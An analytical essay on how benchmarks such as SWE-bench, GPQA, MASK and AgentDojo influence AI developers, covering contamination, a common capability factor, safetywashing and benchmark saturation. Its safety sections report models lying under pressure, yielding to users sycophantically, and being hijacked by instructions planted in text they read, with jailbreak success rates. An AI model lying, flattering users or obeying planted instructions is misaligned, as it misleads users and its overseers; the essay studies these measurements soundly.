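Test items can enter training data by accident, because developers collect huge amounts of text from the internet, including public benchmarks. A developer can also add them on purpose with little risk. Wohnig and colleagues point out that AI tests, unlike important exams for people, have no invigilators and no authority to enforce rules. Outsiders rarely see the training data, although auditors have found signs that some models memorised test items.

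Careful developers search their training data for test items and remove them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes such a check on 1,535 training tasks for agents that work through a command line. The researchers compared these tasks with 3,251 test items, including items from three versions of Terminal-Bench, and looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. A search for identical text alone would miss reworded questions. Even the more thorough check has to leave in tasks that merely resemble the test, because the training set is meant to provide practice on similar tasks.

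## Would developers have built the same thing anyway?

Developers trained models on huge numbers of tasks like those in SWE-bench, but this doesn't show that SWE-bench was the reason. A benchmark can lead a developer to prioritize an ability. The priority can also come first, if academics write tests of abilities that companies are already working on, or if companies report the tests that suit their plans. The benchmark and the priority can also share a cause. For example, programmers' demand for AI help gave companies a reason to build coding agents and researchers a reason to test them.

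Nobody can measure a benchmark's counterfactual influence directly. Suppose developers together spent $2 million a month on automatic software repair before a benchmark appeared, and $10 million a month a year later. If their spending would have reached $8 million a month without the benchmark, it caused $2 million of the $8 million increase, so its counterfactual share, q, is 0.25. Company accounts could confirm what developers spent before and after, but nobody can observe what they would have spent without the benchmark.

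### 2023 without SWE-bench

Imagine that Yang and Jimenez had never sketched their idea on a whiteboard, and that everything else in 2023 was the same. The three explanations differ in what they predict for the real world, where the benchmark did appear:

| Explanation | Timing | Choice of training tasks | Similar tasks outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench caused the priority | Work on software repair speeds up after October 2023, and above all after Devin's score in March 2024 | Developers copy the test's features: Python, GitHub issues, pass-or-fail software tests | Scores rise more slowly than on the test |
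| SWE-bench followed from the priority | Plans, budgets and internal tests date from before October 2023 | Tasks match products that companies had already planned | Scores rise about as fast |
| Both had a common cause, such as customer demand | Agents and tests appear at about the same time | Tasks match customers' work and resemble the test only where that work does | Scores rise about as fast wherever demand is similar |

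Without SWE-bench, another group would probably have built a similar test before long, because the raw material was public and OpenAI had already written one coding benchmark. If that test had appeared six months later, SWE-bench would have brought the work forward by about that long. SWE-bench could still have had a lasting effect on details that another group might have chosen differently, such as the focus on Python.

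### Signs of influence

All 12 projects in SWE-bench use Python, so if the benchmark steered developers, their models should have improved more at repairing Python programs than programs in other languages. Yang and colleagues built SWE-bench Multilingual by applying SWE-bench's collection method to 42 more projects, which yielded 300 items in nine languages. The best methods for SWE-bench did markedly worse on these items. Existing agents often relied on tools made for Python, which the researchers describe as "effectively overfitting" to the original test.

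Newer models show a similar gap. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.1% of 60 Python tasks and 15.0% of 60 tasks in Go, another programming language. The 21-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, did only 10 points better in Python, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap between languages has other possible explanations. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) also found that models did much better in Python, but 77.1% of its issues were of medium or high difficulty, compared with 61.2% in SWE-bench Verified. Some languages are also harder because programmers have to manage memory themselves. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) found that models were generally stronger in both Python and Java, and suggests this is because pretraining text contains so much of both. SWE-bench's influence can't easily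 explain the Java result, since the benchmark has no Java projects.

*Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) had models write a test that reproduces a reported bug, instead of fixing the bug. All 12 combinations of model and method succeeded more often in Python than overall. SWE-bench doesn't score this skill, so the result suggests a general advantage in Python. SWE-bench may still have had an influence, because an agent may practise reproducing bugs while it learns to fix them.

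These comparisons also measure the gap at only one point in time. Models may have been better at Python long before SWE-bench, especially since HumanEval, the earlier standard test, used Python too. A gap that widened after developers adopted SWE-bench would be better evidence of influence.

A clearer case is Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding that newer models outperform older ones on lettered multiple-choice questions. Customers rarely need a model to choose between A, B, C and D, so the popularity of multiple-choice benchmarks is a good explanation for this lead and customer demand is a poor one. Causing it would not be much of an achievement for a benchmark, though.

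Scores on a test can also rise quickly because its tasks were chosen from those that current models fail, as Goel warned. In *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited interview from The Transcript Desk, METR's founder Beth Barnes makes a similar point and adds that developers create artificial training data for these tests. Since both effects produce a fast rise, we can't tell from its size alone how much effort developers made.

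Developers have sometimes said they chose a goal with a test in mind. A few months before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, three people at OpenAI decided to use Olympiad problems to train a model that could think for hours and write proofs, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. In a post that Willison quotes, the model's developers call the problems "the perfect challenge" for new methods on tasks that are hard to check. Experts need hours to grade an Olympiad proof, whereas every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. The OpenAI team took its target from an outside test, but one that suited a research goal it already had.

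OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduces FrontierScience, a set of expert-written science questions, as a "north star" that lets the company see where its models fail and what to improve. This is good evidence that a developer uses benchmarks to direct its work, but it does little to show that outsiders can direct that work, because OpenAI created FrontierScience itself.

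### What developers were already doing

AI coding tools were a business before SWE-bench existed. GitHub began selling its Copilot assistant to the general public in June 2022. In October 2023, the month SWE-bench came out, GitHub's owner, Microsoft, reported more than a million paying users. At $10 a month each, they would have brought in about $120 million a year, which was reason enough to improve coding models. David Rein, who led the work on GPQA and now works at METR, says in the Transcript Desk interview that many AI companies seem to be trying to make models do economically useful work.

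Developers had also begun to work on agents before SWE-bench. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to browse the web in 2021, and in July 2023 it gave paying ChatGPT users a tool that let the model write and run code. SWE-bench therefore can't have started work on agents in general. But neither system repaired large software projects, so the benchmark may have directed existing work towards that task.

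Companies also have many unpublished tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, the company's internal measure of capability draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Public benchmarks probably count for more than internal ones, because customers and rivals see only the public scores and engineers can model an internal test on a public one. If all the tests counted equally, a single university benchmark would have almost no influence.

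In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that models also substantially influence the benchmarks that measure them. Researchers write tests that current models find hard but might soon pass. A benchmark's release may therefore coincide with a burst of progress because the researchers timed it well.

SWE-bench probably made little difference to whether developers built coding agents at all. It probably had more influence on the form of the training tasks, since SWE-Gym reused SWE-bench's scripts, and other university groups and Alibaba then produced more tasks of the same kind.

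### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different subjects, which is another reason to doubt that a single test can steer developers. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Some pairs had only a few models in common, and comparing models released years apart raises the correlations, because a much newer model beats an old one at almost everything.

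One explanation is a common factor, a single number for each model that helps to predict all its scores. In its simplest form:

s = λ·g + u

Here s is a model's score on a test, relative to the average model, g is the model's general ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and u is everything else, including special skills and luck. If u is always small, a developer can hardly raise one score without raising the others. A popular benchmark might then make developers work harder, but it couldn't make them favour one ability over another.

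Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measures how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores a common factor explains. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The analysis covers benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores.

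The first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive, so a model that ranked high on it tended to do well on all the benchmarks. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight, 0.30, and SWE-bench Verified had 0.23. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Its weights were positive for tests of agents, such as OSWorld (0.35), and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics, such as the top tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The remaining components were small enough to be noise.

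Older data suggest a stronger common factor. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that the first component captured 70.8% of the variance in 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability tests. Those models ranged from half a billion to more than 50 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes a common factor look stronger. Epoch AI's figure may also be somewhat too high, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of similar models.

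After a factor explains half the variance, the standard deviation of the remaining variation is still √0.5, or 71%, of the original, although some of that is noise. For example, across 34 models from 10 developers in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores had a correlation of 0.72, but a model's GPQA score typically differed by about 8 points from the value predicted from its SWE-bench score. Google's models averaged 5.5 points above the prediction and Anthropic's averaged 6.9 points below it.

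Anthropic has also continued to favour coding. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's results in the two subjects with its general score. Most generations did better than expected in software engineering and worse in mathematics, though the gap in mathematics may be closing. The general score includes the coding tests, so the comparison somewhat understates how far the models' coding stands out from their other abilities. Developers evidently can favour one ability over another, but Anthropic might have favoured coding even without SWE-bench, because customers paid for it.

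### Why a strong common factor fits both answers

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

A small calculation shows why the scores look alike. Let each score be x + e, where x has a variance of 4 across models and e is separate variation on each test with a variance of 1. The correlation between any two tests is then

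4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

In the deep world, x is the model's general ability. In the contingent world, x is the amount its developer spent on every skill separately. The correlation is 0.8 in both, but removing a benchmark could have very different effects. In the deep world, developers would keep improving general ability, and the skill the benchmark had measured would improve with it. In the contingent world, progress on that skill would stop if the benchmark was the only reason developers worked on it.

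The common factor can even include the effects of a benchmark. If all developers respond to a new test in the same way, their newer models will beat the older ones on it, as they do on other tests. The response strengthens the correlations between tests, and the analysis cannot distinguish it from a general improvement.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, in which developers have to pay for each skill separately. It considers their heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. If developers do have to pay this way, the choice of skills matters a great deal, but one cannot tell from the scores whether benchmark authors or customers made that choice.

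### GPQA and the purpose of its authors

A team at New York University wrote GPQA for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their human judges. In the Transcript Desk interview, Rein calls this problem a major motivation. If a model answers a chemistry question that its supervisor can't, the supervisor needs a reliable way to decide whether to trust the answer. To test such a method, researchers need questions whose answers experts know but other intelligent people can't easily find, even online. Experts in other subjects therefore tried GPQA's questions too. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham says this showed that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists.

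In one such experiment, two models could argue for different answers in front of a judge who doesn't know the subject. The researchers would measure whether the debate made the judge more likely to choose the experts' answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether debate helps a weaker judge reward a stronger model's correct answers during training.

Developers used GPQA more simply, by counting how many questions a model answered correctly by itself. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the o1 model, called GPQA Diamond a "difficult intelligence benchmark". OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to take the test, and o1 outscored them. The company cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect. OpenAI later labelled the test "PhD Science Questions" in a chart. In December 2025 it cited GPQA as a science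 benchmark on which its models' scores had risen from 39% to 92% in two years.

Ren and colleagues found that GPQA scores had a correlation of 0.78 with a model's general capability, higher than the average of 0.68 between pairs of capability tests. They conclude that GPQA offers little insight beyond general capability, and that companies could present a higher score as progress in safety. This is a fair criticism of the score, but it applies less to the experiments GPQA was designed for, which measure how much a method improves the judge's accuracy.

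There is little public evidence that GPQA changed how OpenAI built o1. Between GPT-4o and o1, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. Accuracy on AIME also rose, from roughly 10% to 74%. Large gains in both physics and contest mathematics suggest that o1 had become better at long calculations in general, rather than at GPQA in particular. The biology result is less certain because only about 20 questions, or 10% of the test, cover biology.

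GPQA may have helped make graduate-level science a standard item in release announcements. OpenAI kept science as a goal when GPQA became too easy, and wrote FrontierScience to replace it. The New York University group behind GPQA wanted to encourage research on oversight, but a company can report a GPQA score without doing any. Developers adopted the test about as widely as they adopt any benchmark, yet the group could not decide what they used it for. GPQA may have had a substantial effect on developers' science scores and almost none on their oversight research.

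### Studies that could separate the explanations

A useful study would track the gap between models' scores in Python and in other languages over time. Researchers could collect tasks in Python, Java and Go using SWE-bench's method, then run downloadable models from 2022 to 2026 on all of them with the same scaffold. If SWE-bench steered developers, the gap should widen after March 2024. Java would be a control, since it is common in pretraining data but absent from SWE-bench. If the amount of pretraining text explains the progress, scores in Python and Java should rise together.

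The result could depend on how the researchers measure improvement. If the Python score rose from 10% to 50% and the Go score from 5% to 30%, Python would have gained 15 percentage points more than Go. But the odds of success would have risen by nearly the same factor, ninefold in Python and about eightfold in Go. The researchers should therefore choose their measure before they see the scores.

Another approach is to keep tests secret. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham suggests building two unrelated private tests, perhaps one of video games and one of dull office work, and checking whether models improve on both at once. Simultaneous improvement would suggest a general ability that doesn't depend on published targets. This method could fail if a developer happens to buy a training environment that resembles one of the hidden tests.

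A randomised experiment could measure the effect of publication more directly. A group with tasks in ten programming languages could pair languages of similar popularity, publish the tasks for one language in each pair at random, and keep the others private. If developers adopted the test and their models then improved faster in the published languages, publication would be the likely cause. With only five pairs, the experiment could detect only a large effect. It would measure how a benchmark steers developers between similar tasks, but not whether they would have worked on software repair anyway.

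A funder could find out whether benchmarks start new kinds of work by publishing a random half of a collection of finished tests and holding back the rest for a year. But at the 2% chance of adoption assumed earlier, developers would probably adopt none of ten published tests. The funder would need many more tests, or ones unusually likely to be adopted.

Developers' own records would be the most direct evidence. Dated plans and budgets could show whether a company had decided before October 2023 to train models on software repair, and whether it changed its plans after Devin's result. An outside auditor could check these records without publishing the company's methods. Even so, the records could not show exactly what the company would have done without SWE-bench.

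## Safety benchmarks, where commercial demand is weaker

It is hard to tell how much SWE-bench influenced developers, because companies were already selling AI coding tools when it came out. Safety benchmarks are more informative because few customers choose a model for refusing to help with a biological weapon or for rarely lying under pressure. If developers report academic safety tests and work to improve their scores, customer demand is a less likely explanation than it is for coding.

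Customers do pay for some kinds of safety, however. A firm that lets an AI agent read its email wants the agent to ignore instructions hidden in a stranger's message. Laws matter too. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says in the December version of its safety framework (xAI, 2025) that it complies with a California law on frontier AI, and the June version (xAI, 2026) takes its four main risk areas from a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Company frameworks in turn serve as a point of reference for legislation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), so it is hard to say whether the laws or the frameworks came first.

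Companies also care about their reputations. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) pointed out in July 2025 that xAI had launched the model without a system card. xAI published one the following month. The bad press may have prompted this, or xAI may have planned to publish the card all along.

### University tests in system cards

Safety benchmarks were absent from the 2025 release announcements that Baack and colleagues studied, but by September 2026 OpenAI had a separate public page on safety. That page, *Safety overview* (2026), reported on the day GPT-6 Astra was released that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own policy. Scores on outside tests mostly appear in system cards, and three university tests illustrate how long they continue to appear there.

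AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, measures how often attackers can hijack an AI agent by planting malicious instructions in text it reads while doing ordinary tasks with tools such as email. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported attack success rates of 5% and 1% for two versions of the model. Five months later, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 33%. In that card, xAI said that safety training had greatly improved the model's robustness, but did not mention that the earlier model had done far better on AgentDojo. Differences in the test set-up might explain part of the change. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) has no AgentDojo result. xAI may have dropped the test because the score was embarrassing or because it preferred newer tests.

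Cybench, from Stanford, consists of 40 hacking exercises from professional-level competitions. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of them and Grok 4 solved 43%, but with so few exercises the difference could be due to chance. xAI reasoned that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase the risk of cyberattacks because it was no better at hacking than rival models. This argument is weak because the rivals might already be dangerous. Anthropic also used Cybench and gave it its own section in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025.

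Developers are now moving away from Cybench. xAI's August card for Grok 4.6 leaves it out. Anthropic's September 2026 summary of the hacking results for Claude Mythos 5.1 singled out four other tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, though this is weaker evidence than the xAI card because a summary need not mention every test. Developers had good reason to look for something harder. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that AI agents solved 93% of cybersecurity problems, up from 15% in 2024.

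Universities have supplied some of the replacements. The Grok 4.6 card reports results on Berkeley's CyberGym, in which an agent must reproduce known software flaws, and the University of Illinois's CVE-Bench, in which it must exploit flaws in web applications. For CyberGym, xAI took rivals' scores from the rivals' own system cards where it could, which suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic report the test too. Academic groups can therefore still get their tests adopted in this area, although a test may last only a year or two. Hacking is also the part of safety closest to a commercial product, because the same skills help customers find and fix flaws in their own software.

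BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, comes from New York University and covers nine kinds of social bias, including race, age and religion. An ambiguous item might mention an old man and a young man and ask which one is bad with computers. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a biased model picks the old man. A second version of each item supplies the missing fact. Anthropic reported BBQ scores in its 2025 system cards. In July 2026 it described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to its predecessor on "bias and integrity", but did not tie this to a particular test. The xAI card from August has no BBQ score, so there is less evidence that developers still use BBQ than that they use the newer hacking tests.

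The scores below come from xAI's model cards. A higher score is worse on every test in the table, because it means the model answers questions about weapons more accurately, is better at hacking or lies more often.

| Test | Grok 4 (2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (knowledge relevant to biological weapons) | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory troubleshooting) | 55% | 54% | 67% |
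| Cybench (hacking) | 43% | 53% | Not reported |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | 43% | 27% | 1.9%, with different grading |

The biology tests have lasted longer than Cybench, but they are not purely university work. Non-profits played a large part in the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 credits the Center for AI Safety with contributing to its use of the test.

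Outsiders depend on developers to disclose such results, and developers have become less open in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about training data, computing, capabilities, risks and usage policies. Its average fell from 58 points to 40 in a year, according to Lynch's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The average isn't a count of published safety scores, and it may have fallen mainly because companies disclosed less about their training data.

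### Numerical limits in safety frameworks

A benchmark could have more influence if a developer promised not to release a model that scored beyond a certain limit. Developers can make such promises in their safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they handle catastrophic risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a safety framework.

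xAI went further than most by tying a limit to a public benchmark. The benchmark was MASK, which tests honesty separately from knowledge. The tester first puts the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie, then asks for its belief in a neutral setting and compares the two answers. A model that is simply mistaken gives the same wrong answer twice, which doesn't count as a lie.

xAI's limits changed considerably in sixteen months:

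- In a February draft, xAI (2025) gave 65% as an example of a limit on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. It also gave 15% as an example for the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities.
- In the December framework, xAI required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK. It also required the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal test of biology and chemistry, which xAI had developed with the non-profit SecureBio. The framework listed WMDP and Cybench but set no limits for them.
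- The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 names neither MASK nor WMDP and contains no numerical limits. xAI says only that it uses "a set of benchmarks" and regularly reviews them.

The Grok 4.6 card says that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. The published framework contains no such numerical thresholds, so readers cannot check this. xAI may have kept internal limits, but it no longer has a public commitment that depends on WMDP or MASK.

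The MASK limit was also so loose that Grok 4, which lied in 43% of cases, would have passed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned AI. The objection is reasonable, because a model could answer MASK's questions honestly and still behave dangerously as an agent. The example limit for WMDP-Bio was much stricter. Grok 4 scored 87% without safeguards, so it could have met a 65% limit only if its safeguards had blocked many of the questions.

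This is also weak evidence of what a university group can achieve alone, because the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI helped build both MASK and WMDP alongside academic researchers. A non-profit with policy expertise probably finds it easier to get a test into a company's framework than a university group would.

There is one sign that test results changed a product. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI says it added filters for restricted biological and chemical questions in response to its results on dangerous knowledge. That card's April results can't have been the original reason, because the Grok 4.1 card had already reported on such filters in November. Earlier results may have been, but xAI may also have wanted to satisfy regulators and avoid a scandal.

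### The safetywashing argument

The safety test scores that developers report may improve without any work on safety. Ren and colleagues argued this in 2024 and used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general progress as safety progress.

They gave each model a capability score based on the common factor in its results on ordinary benchmarks. They also turned every safety score around where necessary, so that a higher number always meant a safer model. Then they ranked the models on both scores and calculated Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

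ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A negative correlation would mean that more capable models tend to be less safe.

Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. The results for chat models varied enormously:

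| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, missing fact supplied | Answers from the stated facts | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Does not fall back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
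| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |

Scores on tests of moral knowledge mostly correlated with capability, while scores on tests of how models tend to behave did not. The researchers warn against treating this as a rule, because they found it hard to predict how a test's scores would correlate with capability before measuring them.

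BBQ, built by a group at New York University, measures bias with ambiguous questions and includes, for comparison, versions that supply the missing fact. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless presented better scores on the comparison questions as a safety result. GPQA was similarly repurposed when companies turned it from an oversight test into a science exam, and in both cases the researchers who built the benchmark had no control over how companies used it.

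A test that correlates with capability can still be useful. The Brier score, for example, measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from what turns out to be true. Across chat models it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, so it is little help in finding which model judges its own uncertainty best. But the score depends on both how well the probabilities match reality and how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones. Adjusting a single model's probabilities mainly changes the first, so researchers can use the Brier score to compare two ways of adjusting them.

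As with ordinary benchmarks, the correlation doesn't show why the scores rise together. The richest developers may pay for both the largest models and the most safety training. And a regulator would want to know if scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, such as WMDP, rise with capability.

These replies defend such tests as measurements, but they don't show that the tests influence developers. If a score rises whenever a developer trains a better model, the developer would probably have achieved most of the rise without the test, which would make q, the counterfactual share, low. The tests at the bottom of the table are more promising for someone who wants to influence developers, because general progress alone won't improve those scores.

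### Improvements that capability does not explain

MASK, released in 2025, was partly a response to the safetywashing problem, and some of the researchers who had described that problem worked on it. According to xAI's summary, larger models may become more accurate without becoming more honest. A lower rate of lying on MASK is therefore better evidence of deliberate work on honesty than a higher score on TruthfulQA.

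xAI did such work. During training it had a language model judge how bad the model's behaviour was and reduced the reward accordingly, sometimes in environments designed to provoke that behaviour. The rate of lying on MASK fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20. But xAI suggests that the newer model may simply have become better at following instructions. The later drop to 1.9% is not comparable, because xAI stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. Under the new rules Grok 4.6 lied more often than Grok 4.5, which scored 0.67%.

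Overconfidence is another case where a large improvement is hard to interpret. xAI compared its models' stated confidence in their answers to Humanity's Last Exam with how often they were right. The error fell from 58 percentage points for Grok 4 to 19 for Grok 4.20. But the error can fall because a model gets more answers right, even if its stated confidence stays the same. For example, a model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 60 points if it gets 30% of the answers right, and 40 points if it gets 50% right.

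Sycophancy is a better test case, since Ren and colleagues had found that more capable models were worse at resisting it. Anthropic's test measures how often a model changes its answer when a user suggests a wrong one. Grok 4 did so 7% of the time and Grok 4.20 did so 4% of the time, an improvement that runs against the earlier trend. On xAI's internal test, which compares the model's replies to users with opposite beliefs, the rate only fell from 36% to 35%. The training may have taught the model to resist one kind of pressure without making it much less sycophantic in general. The clearer improvement was also on a test built by a company, so it provides little evidence about academic influence.

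Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on xAI's standard set, which mixes published attacks with ones xAI found. On StrongREJECT, an academic test from a Berkeley-led team, the share rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. The rates are low and the rise could be due to chance, but one would not expect this pattern if xAI were training hard to do well on the Berkeley test.

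Developers can also check for narrow improvements with their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies the alignment tests that the company built after training the model, because the model could not have been trained to do well on them. The company adds that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere.

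## Saturation: when a test stops separating the best models

Developers stopped reporting MMLU results, and later began to move away from Cybench, once their models scored near the maximum on each. Every successful benchmark risks saturation, which limits the number of months for which a test can redirect developers' work (T in the leverage formula).

### Saturation, stagnation and human level

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are also near the highest score that models seem able to reach on it. People often use the word differently, to mean that models have reached human level. If the scores are too close to separate but not near that highest score, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may start separating models again when someone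 invents a better training method.

Reaching human level does not necessarily saturate a test. On GPQA Diamond, the 198-question version of GPQA that developers usually report, specialists score about 65% in their own fields, according to CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results. OpenAI's o1 outscored people with PhDs on it in 2024, but in late 2025 the five best models' scores still spanned almost five percentage points. Scores can also bunch together well below human level.

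### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues built an index from the scores of the five best models on each benchmark. They give a score s the standard error √(s(1 − s)/m), where m is the "effective" number of items. They then compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

R is the normalised range, and S is the saturation index. S equals 1 if all five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Saturation is "low" when S is from 0.01 up to 0.3, "high" from 0.7, and "very high" from 0.9.

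Suppose the best model scores 94% and the fifth scores 90% on a test with 400 items. By default, Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of items, which is 20 here. This gives the gap a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, so R is 0.47 and S is about 0.80, which is high saturation. If m is 400 instead, the same scores give a standard error of 1.9 points, an R of 2.09 and an S of about 0.01, which is low saturation.

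The researchers chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and look unsaturated almost automatically. But the square root does not estimate how noisy the scores are. In the example, it makes the standard error 4.5 times as large as the usual formula does, so a gap that would normally count as statistically significant no longer does.

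Counting every item doesn't give a reliable label either. If five equally good models have independent errors, the highest score will on average exceed the lowest by about 2.3 times the standard error of a single score. That makes R about 1.6 and S about 0.07, so the test would get a low-saturation label even though all five models are equally good on it.

The formula also ignores that all the models answer the same items. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on translating advanced mathematics into the proof language Lean. All nine solved 129 of the 341 tasks and none solved 59, so only the other 153 distinguished between them. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the higher scorer solved at least 95% of the tasks that the lower scorer solved. When successes overlap this much, a small gap is stronger evidence of a real difference than it would be between models tested on different items.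 If the 94% model in the example solved everything the 90% model solved, plus 16 more items, the standard error of the gap would be only about one percentage point.

The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for measuring how saturated any one of them is. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the full number of items, the ranking of their 60 benchmarks changed little, with a correlation of 0.92. But only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same category out of five.

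S also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, because its ceiling is the best score so far. LiveBench, whose authors regularly replace its questions, has an S of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79% on it. The researchers themselves call this stagnation.

### Results for 60 benchmarks

To choose their benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 used in 61 model reports that developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards. They then added some from widely cited papers and others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages.

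Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above. "Nearly half" is a rough figure because the categories depend heavily on the choice of m. It also probably reflects the benchmarks that developers adopted more than the many they ignored.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated by this measure, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 for the newer group and 0.60 for the older one. This trend is not statistically significant, though age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression on several features. The high rate among new benchmarks means that a test can lose much of its power to separate the best models within two years.

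Size was the other consistent predictor, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly built into the formula. If the 94% and 90% scores came from a test with 10,000 items instead of 400, m would be 100 and S would fall from 0.80 to about 0.34 without any change in the models. Large tests can detect smaller differences, but the correlation adds little evidence for that.

Benchmarks did not seem to saturate faster when developers reported them more often. The number of developers' reports that included a test had almost no correlation with its saturation (0.05). Developers may still train towards the tests they report, because most of the sample had already appeared in at least five reports, leaving few ignored tests for comparison. Rising general ability may also improve models' scores on popular and obscure tests alike.

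### Private test sets and expert authors

Benchmark authors often keep their items private in the hope that the test will last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no measurable benefit and advise authors not to rely on secrecy alone. But their study could hardly have detected a benefit, because it included only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones. About 52% of all 60 had an index below 0.7, so even if all four private tests had been below it, the chance of drawing four such tests at random would have been about 7%.

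Keeping a test private stops a model from memorising the answers, but it probably doesn't prevent saturation, because a model that has learned to do the task will score well whether or not the items are public.

The researchers are more hopeful about expert curation, by which they mean that experts wrote or selected the items. They found that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and their abstract presents this as one of the main findings. But tests written by crowd workers were considerably older on average, which makes it hard to separate the effect of expertise from that of age. When the researchers analyzed the factors jointly, only age and size stood out.

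Two of their own examples of expert-curated benchmarks, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, also count against a strong effect. MATH-500 has an index of 0.92 because the five best models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. The scores they list for GPQA Diamond give an index of about 0.88 when calculated with the correct item count of 198. Expert authors may delay saturation, particularly if they write harder questions than crowd workers can, but they don't guarantee a delay.

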